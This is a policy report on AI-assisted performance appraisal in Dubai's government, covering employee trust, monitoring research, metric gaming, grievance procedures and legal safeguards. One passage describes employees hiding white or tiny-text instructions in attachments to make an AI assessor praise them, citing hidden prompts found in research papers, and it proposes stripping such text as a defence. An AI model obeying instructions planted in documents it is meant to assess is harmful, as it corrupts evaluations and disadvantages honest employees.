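Feedback written by AI raised employees' collections by 12.9% on average, but believing that AI had written it lowered them by 5.4%. AI pointed out about 24 mistakes in each email, compared with 11 for managers. Employees who thought the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI, though the effect was weaker among longer-serving employees.

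The company collected the most when it passed off AI feedback as a manager's, which no government could defend. For an honest employer, the relevant comparison is between AI feedback labelled as AI and managers' feedback labelled as managers', and the company collected 6.9% more with the AI feedback. But the feedback was for coaching, and the human resources department kept control of promotions and dismissals. Employees have less reason to dispute a list of mistakes that doesn't affect their rating.

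Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) pooled 53 studies with 24,578 participants in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* and still found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and trust. The results depended on the type of interaction and the extent of the decision. Some outcomes, such as whether people wanted to pursue a job, concern applicants more than existing staff.

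Academe Blog's *Why Accuracy Alone Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a review that found AI appraisal systems consistently improved reliability and predictive accuracy. This finding is more positive than the experiments on leadership and work quality would justify. But the improvements didn't automatically lead employees to trust the systems or consider them fair, because employees also cared about how a system reached its result.

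People are more favourable to AI evaluation when they distrust human evaluators. The University of New Hampshire (2025) reported that employees who feared a biased evaluation tended to trust AI more, while those who expected bias in their favour leaned towards a human evaluator, by 5.08 to 4.43 out of 7. Employees were also more likely to consider leaving after a biased negative review from a person than from AI.

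Effort can follow the same pattern. The Kelley School of Business described experiments in which people learned that a senior manager or an AI system might conduct their annual review. Members of underrepresented minority groups put in more effort under AI, and white men put in less. These American groups don't correspond to Dubai's mix of citizens and foreigners, so DGHR would have to ask its own employees whom they trust.

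A fair tool might satisfy employees whom managers overlook and upset those whom managers favour. The appraisals would be fairer, but the number of disputes could stay the same.

Any survey of employees should start before they receive their ratings, because people tend to approve of a process that treats them well. In the first experiment by Newman and colleagues, promotions scored 4.89 for fairness and layoffs 4.26, a gap almost as large as the one between managers and the algorithm. Employees' satisfaction with AI appraisals also needs more research. *The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal* (2025) points out that researchers have paid it less attention than ethical concerns such as fairness and surveillance.

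### What monitoring does to employees

An AI record needs data about people's work, and collecting that data automatically is a form of electronic monitoring. Dubai may have some experience with this. Tong and colleagues, citing a 2020 article, mention that Dubai's customs agency licensed a program from the company Enaible that tracks employees' workflow, gives each person a "productivity score" and suggests ways to work more efficiently. They don't report how the agency used the program or what resulted.

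Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 groups of participants.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

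These correlations are small. If half of all employees were satisfied with their jobs, a correlation of −0.10 would mean that roughly 45% of monitored employees were satisfied, compared with 55% of the others. The result for performance is more awkward for employers, because they usually monitor people to improve their performance.

Three quarters of the performance samples came from laboratories, where a typical task might last a few minutes. The eight field samples gave a correlation of 0.04, still too close to zero to establish a benefit. However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* describes research by Devasheesh Bhave in which employees who handled calls performed better the more often their employer monitored them, though calls are far easier to count and compare than policy advice.

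*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found a small positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on assigned tasks. The version the team later published, with more data, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Both versions linked monitoring to stress.

The purpose of monitoring might change these effects, but the evidence is weak. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring for appraisal, loss prevention or profit had a correlation of −0.20 with employees' attitudes. Monitoring meant to help people develop had a correlation of +0.20, but that figure came from only three samples and the true one could easily have been negative. Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between purposes. They found that monitoring combined with performance targets had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction,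 compared with −0.08 without targets, although only two samples used targets. This is relevant to DGHR because an appraisal combines monitoring with targets.

Surveys and official reports also warn about how employers use monitoring data. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that monitoring was much more strongly linked to poor health and well-being among American workers when employers used it to discipline them or discourage them from speaking up. HRD's *Is it worth it?* summarises a US Government Accountability Office report that found monitoring can reduce injuries, but too much can increase fatigue and the risk of injury.

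Transparency appears to improve employees' attitudes toward monitoring more than it reduces their stress. Ravid and colleagues found that employees felt better about monitoring that was more open and less invasive, but tended to find every type stressful. *The power of precision* (2024), however, linked algorithmic monitoring and performance management to better well-being, especially when employers were open about how the algorithms worked.

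Employees in the debt-collection experiment learned only that AI had written their feedback, so the experiment doesn't settle whether openness backfires. DGHR could also tell employees which records the software reads, who sees them and what it can't decide. That might reassure people who would be alarmed if they were told only that AI was involved.

### Rewarding what can be counted

Even a system that employees trust could lead them to neglect part of their jobs. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991).

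A hypothetical engineer works 40 hours a week, split between processing permits, which software counts, and advising colleagues, which leaves no record. The office needs both. In this example, the value of the engineer's week is the square root of p × a, where p is the hours spent on permits and a is the hours spent on advice. This formula makes each task worthless without the other, which is extreme but keeps the arithmetic simple.

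On a fixed salary, the engineer has no financial reason to prefer either task and spends 20 hours on each, as the manager asked. The office then introduces a bonus for every permit, so only time spent on permits earns extra money. The week still has 40 hours, so any extra time on permits leaves less for advice.

| Hours on permits | Hours on advice | Change in permits processed | Value to the office |
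|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | – | 20 |
| 30 | 10 | +50% | 17.3 |
| 40 | 0 | +100% | 0 |

The software counts every permit correctly, and its figures keep improving while the office gets less from the engineer. Measuring permits better wouldn't help. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can do best by paying a fixed salary even if it measures one task perfectly. This holds if the task it can't measure is essential, the two tasks compete for the employee's effort, and the employee is willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

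The employer could try to measure advice as well, but a poor measure would make pay depend partly on luck. It could also split the job, with some people processing permits for a bonus and others giving advice on a fixed salary. That suits some offices, but an engineer who stopped processing permits might soon give less useful advice.

Unlike the employee in the example, many real employees would keep helping colleagues because they like them or take pride in the work, so the shift would usually be partial. A manager who sees the advice can also reward it in the part of the rating that covers behaviour. And some tasks support each other. If answering colleagues' questions made the engineer faster at permits, a bonus for permits could lead to more advice.

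### English hospitals and waiting times

In the early 2000s the British government gave English hospitals star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described the consequences in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

Bristol Eye Hospital had a target for new patients' first appointments, which are like the permits in the engineer's example, but none for follow-ups, which are like the advice. It met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. The hospital's own incident reports showed that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, which was probably an underestimate.

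Emergency departments had to treat and admit or discharge patients within four hours. The clock started only when a patient came in, so some departments kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target. The recorded time could be accurate and still leave out the wait in the ambulance.

The targets also did a lot of good. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, according to the National Audit Office. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for harmful side effects of the four-hour target across English hospitals and found no evidence of them. Gaming is therefore a reason to watch what a target leaves out, but it doesn't justify giving up measurement.

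### Records written to please a model

Employees assessed by a language model can game the assessment by describing the same work differently. "Helped another team fix a form" and "led a cross-departmental service improvement" may describe the same afternoon's work. If the second version scores better, employees will soon learn to write it. They could also split one project into four achievements, or choose projects that sound impressive. Employees who describe their work plainly would lose out first, and once everyone wrote this way, the records would be longer and less informative.

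Some employees might go further and hide instructions to the AI in an attachment. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers with instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, written in white or tiny text that a person wouldn't notice. This can work because a language model reads both instructions and documents as text, and may follow a sentence it was only supposed to assess. The software should at least strip out invisible text and flag anything that looks like a command.

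Having the model extract only dates and results would remove inflated language, but somebody would still have to check that the entries were true. In a government body with 200 employees and ten entries each, checking a random 5% would mean 100 entries, or 25 hours' work at 15 minutes each. An employee who exaggerated five entries every year would have a 23% chance of being caught in the first year and a 54% chance within three years. Those odds should deter most people if the consequences are serious.

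Publishing the criteria makes gaming easier, since employees can only tailor their entries to a measure they know about. Bevan and Hood suggested making checks less predictable, which is better than keeping the criteria secret. DGHR could publish the targets, the data and how the software uses them, without revealing which entries it will check.

Employees would also gain less by inflating the counts if these served mainly for coaching during the year and a manager who knew the work decided the rating. That would leave more room for disagreement with the manager, but some of that disagreement is worth having. The engineer who spent half the week advising colleagues needs a manager who can give a higher rating than the permit count alone would support.

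## How could an employee challenge a rating that AI helped to produce?

A Dubai government employee who disputes a rating can go to a grievance committee in their own government body, then to a central committee, and finally to court. These routes should stay open if AI helps to produce ratings. But a committee can't properly review a rating from the final score alone. It also needs the records behind the score, an explanation of how the software reached it, and the manager's own view. The official summaries of Dubai's grievance rules don't mention such evidence.

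### Two committees and the courts

The Government of Dubai's *Human Resources Management Law No. 8 of 2018* (2018) requires every government body to have a Grievances and Complaints Committee. The body's director general appoints the committee's chair, deputy and three other members, including specialists in human resources and law. Members can't also sit on the committee that punishes misconduct, but the law doesn't exclude officials who reviewed the same ratings earlier in the appraisal.

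The law clearly allows employees to challenge the lowest rating, "Does not meet expectations", which becomes final only if the employee files no grievance or the committee rejects it. A foreign employee then loses the job, normally with one or two months' notice depending on grade. A citizen first gets a written warning and a six-month development plan. If the citizen's performance doesn't improve, the director general can move them to a job up to two grades lower. They are dismissed only if their next annual appraisal in that job ends in the same final rating. Missing the grievance deadline is therefore much riskier for a foreign employee.

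Employees should be able to challenge higher ratings too. The committee handles complaints against "any decision or measure" by the employee's department, according to UAE Government (2026), and that would include a "meets expectations" rating that left someone without a pay rise. The 2018 appraisal rules also have their own process for requesting a review, as Amos (2018) reported in *New parameters for Dubai Government staff's appraisal*. It is unclear whether an employee must go through that review before filing a grievance.

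Executive Council Resolution No. 4 of 2019 contains the detailed procedure. The official summary, Dubai Media Incorporated's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues Resolution on sanctions, grievances and complaints*, gives a 30-day limit for deciding misconduct cases but no time limit for filing or deciding a grievance.

The second stage changed in 2026, when the ruler issued Decree No. 5 to replace the 2015 rules on the Central Grievances Committee. An employee now has 14 working days to take a complaint to the central committee after receiving written notice of the first committee's decision, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Decree on the Central Grievances Committee*. The employee can also do this if the first committee misses its deadline, so a government body can't block a complaint by ignoring it. The central committee's decision binds the government body, but the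 employee can still go to court.

The Executive Council's chairman can amend any part of Law No. 8, so it may have changed in other ways since 2018. The official portal still described the same committees in August 2026.

The central committee hears complaints on legal grounds, which include misapplying the law, skipping an essential procedure, abusing authority and acting without a valid reason. A factual mistake, such as a project missing from the record, isn't on the published list. An employee could argue that a rating based on an incomplete record lacks a valid reason, but the first committee looks like the better place to correct the facts.

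Under Law No. 8, the lowest rating becomes final when the first committee rejects the grievance, even though the employee can still go to the central committee. A foreign employee with one month's notice could therefore be out of work before the central committee decides. The decree's summary doesn't mention any power to suspend a dismissal in the meantime.

### How Injazati's appeals compare

Federal employees have less time to appeal and, in most cases, only one committee to appeal to.

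| | Dubai government | Federal government, under Injazati |
|---|---|---|
| First committee | In the employee's own body | In the employee's own body |
| Time to file | Not in the official summaries | 5 working days from notice of the final result |
| Second committee | Central Grievances Committee | Federal Government Appeals Committee, for Level 1 ratings only |
| Time to file again | 14 working days | 10 working days |

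Under the rules FAHR published, a federal employee who drops from level 4 to level 3 can lose the chance of a promotion but has no second appeal within the system. Five working days is very little time to discover that software missed a project and find the records that prove it. Employees could do this more easily if they saw the software's summary in November, before anyone rated them.

Even if an employee's complaint succeeds, correcting the rating could be difficult. Once senior officials have approved the calibrated ratings, a federal body can't change them retrospectively without referring the request to FAHR. The rules don't specify whether this also applies when a grievance committee has upheld a complaint, or what happens if the body has already filled its quota of level 4 ratings. The committee might add another level 4 rating, or another employee might have to lose theirs and could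 then file a grievance too.

Dubai's second committee doesn't appear to be limited to cases involving the lowest rating. This matters because many of the likely errors with AI, including the specialist's missing project, would move an employee between "meets" and "exceeds" rather than put their job at risk.

### What the promise about grievances would add

Al Falasi said in November that employees could still file grievances if a decision came from AI. Law No. 8 probably allows this already, because it lets employees challenge a decision or measure that their government body issues, and a rating from the body's software would still be the body's rating. The body would have a weak defence if it argued that the software had made the decision.

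As Al Bayan reported it, he promised employees a way to challenge their ratings but didn't promise to show them the software's records or explain its scores. Without that information, an employee could file on time, get a hearing and still have no way to show what went wrong.

As DGHR's director general, Al Falasi could probably require government bodies to keep the software's records and give them to the employee along with the rating. Law No. 8 lets him issue the decisions and procedural guides needed to apply it, except those reserved for the Executive Council's chairman. The 2018 appraisal resolution gives him a similar power, according to Amos. If a body's own rules conflict with the law, they are void, and DGHR has to ask the body to suspend and correct them.

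DGHR could have a conflict of interest in grievances. The decree gives it a seat on the central panel that decides them, alongside representatives of the Executive Council's General Secretariat and the Supreme Legislative Committee. If DGHR designed or chose the appraisal software, its representative would be helping to judge complaints about that software. The simplest solution would be for the representative to step aside from those complaints, though the panel would then lose a member who understands the appraisal rules.

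### A complaint about the missing project

Suppose the specialist whose file omitted three shared procedures worked for a Dubai body that used the same formula. Suppose also that the manager approved a score of 99% when it should have been 106.5%, and the specialist filed a grievance.

The committee would first need the original records, because the software's summary is accurate but incomplete. It would have to look for what the summary left out, such as the specialist's edits to the new forms, messages about the launch and the other department's account of who did the work. It would also need a list of the files the software searched, which would show whether the software had missed the project altogether or had found it and credited somebody else.

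The specialist may not be able to collect all this alone. Law No. 8 bars employees from disclosing information they learned through their work unless the director general gives written permission. Giving a file to the body's own committee probably doesn't count as disclosure, but a cautious employee might hesitate to copy another department's records. Employees must also hand back all work documents when they leave, so someone who loses their job over a rating may no longer have the evidence. It would be fairer for the committee to obtain the records itself.

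Next, the committee would need the formula and the figures behind the score. It could then see that the software had counted 10 procedures instead of 13, and quickly correct the total. If the specialist did only some of the work on the missing three, the committee could recalculate the score with partial credit for them.

A language model that had read the whole file and simply proposed "meets expectations" would be much harder to check. The committee could ask it for reasons, but it can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the rating. The committee would learn more by having the same version of the model rate the original file 20 times, then another 20 times with the project added. If "exceeds expectations" came up three times in the first batch and 16 times in the second, the missing project clearly mattered.

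This works only if the body has kept the original file, the instructions and the exact version of the model. If the supplier replaced the model in January, a test in March would show how the new model rates the specialist, but the complaint is about the old model's rating. Even a good test doesn't establish the right rating, because the model may give too much or too little credit for the project. People still have to decide what the project was worth.

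The committee could next ask for the manager's own judgement. If the manager had written "about 105%" before seeing the software's score, and then approved 99%, the committee could ask what changed, though there might be a good reason. If the manager wrote nothing and pressed "approve", the committee has no human assessment to review, and it should ask the manager to make one now, starting from the complete record.

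Finally, the committee would need the power to change the rating. If it could only cancel the rating and send the file back, the same software might produce 99% again from the same incomplete project file. Law No. 8 lets the first committee "decide" grievances, and the decree makes the central committee's decisions binding, but neither the law nor the decree's summary specifies whether a committee can replace a rating with its own.

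An employee who wins a challenge late can also lose money. Law No. 8 bars backdated promotions, and it classes pay rises as "financial promotions", so the ban appears to cover them too. Suppose the right rating would have brought the specialist an extra 1,500 dirhams a month from March, but the committee didn't correct the rating until the end of July. The specialist would lose five months of the increase, or 7,500 dirhams. The central committee's plan for 2026 to 2028 includes faster decisions and simpler filing, according to Dubai Media Office's *Central Grievance Committee for Dubai Government Employees announces Strategic Plan for 2026–2028*.

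Correcting one rating wouldn't help other employees with the same problem. Everyone who worked on another department's project might have lost credit in the same way, but the decree requires the central committee to keep its documents and decisions strictly confidential, so each employee might have to discover the fault alone. If the confidentiality rules allow it, the committee could tell DGHR about the fault without naming anyone, and DGHR could then have every affected file checked.

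### Why a manager's approval may not be enough

Requiring a manager to approve every score is an obvious safeguard. How much it protects employees depends on what the manager does before approving a score.

Suppose a manager has 20 proposed scores to approve, and the software has missed a project in two of them. If the manager checks five files at random, there is a 55% chance that neither faulty file is among them. The chance of overlooking both errors is even higher, because the links in a faulty summary all work and don't show that a project is missing. To notice the omission, the manager has to remember the project or ask the employee.

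Psychologists call excessive trust in a computer's advice automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. A manager who overlooks a project because the summary doesn't mention it makes a mistake very similar to the first. But managers know their staff better than the participants knew the flight task, so they may catch more errors.

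Managers may overrule software to avoid conflict, as in the experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys. They could accept a wrong score when nobody is likely to complain and raise a correct one when somebody is, so quiet employees would fare worst.

It would help if managers wrote down a provisional rating before seeing the software's, and this would give a grievance committee a record to review. It takes time that the software was supposed to save, so a government body might require it only for employees near the boundary between two ratings. DGHR could also test managers with practice files that each leave out a known project. If managers noticed only six omissions in 20 files, their approval would be a poor safeguard.

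Law No. 8 requires people to make some of the later decisions. Only the director general can approve promotions or end a citizen's employment, and those powers can't be delegated. Some others can, but only in writing and to senior employees. Software therefore can't lawfully promote or dismiss a citizen by itself. But a dismissal based on a wrong rating does just as much harm when the director general signs it, and the director general is even further from the original records than the line manager.

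### Data protection and AI rules in Dubai

Data protection law would probably not help employees much. The UAE's main law on personal data, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, gives people the right to see and correct data about themselves and to object to some automated decisions, but as enacted it exempts government data and the government authorities that handle personal data. The records might stay exempt even if a private company supplied the software, because the exemption covers the data as well as the authorities.

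Dubai's Law No. 26 of 2015 binds the emirate's government bodies, but it mainly covers publishing and exchanging data. It separates open data, which anyone can use, from shared data, which bodies exchange under set conditions. This could affect whether an appraisal tool may use another body's records, but it is little help to an employee who wants to know why their score is too low.

In 2019, Smart Dubai, now part of Digital Dubai, published AI ethics principles that are closer to what that employee needs. They call for AI systems to be fair, transparent, accountable and explainable, but they are voluntary guidance, like the white paper DGHR presented in June. An employee could quote them to a committee in support of a complaint, but the complaint itself would have to be based on Law No. 8, the appraisal rules or the decree. DGHR could solve much of this problem by including these principles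 in a binding decision on appraisals.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is a useful comparison, though it doesn't govern how Dubai appraises its own staff. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate workers' performance and behaviour or are used for decisions on promotion or dismissal. It makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as tidying up a document, but not for systems that profile people. A tool that summarised and assessed each employee's year would probably count as high-risk even if a manager chose the final rating.

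Developers of such systems must manage their risks, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. That includes helping the people in charge to stay aware of automation bias. Employers have duties of their own:

- They must tell workers and their representatives before they start using the system.
- The people who oversee it must have the training and authority to do so.
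- Employers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them.
- Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

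EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions, and a manager's signature doesn't necessarily exempt a rating from those limits. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, a rating proposed by AI might count as an automated decision if managers almost always accept it.

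Under rules like these, the specialist would have known about the software in advance and could have asked how it affected the rating. Keeping logs for six months might still not be long enough. If the software processed the project file in December, the specialist went to the first committee in February, and the central committee rejected the complaint in June, the logs could be gone by the time the case reached court. Dubai would do better to make government bodies keep the logs until every appeal is over.
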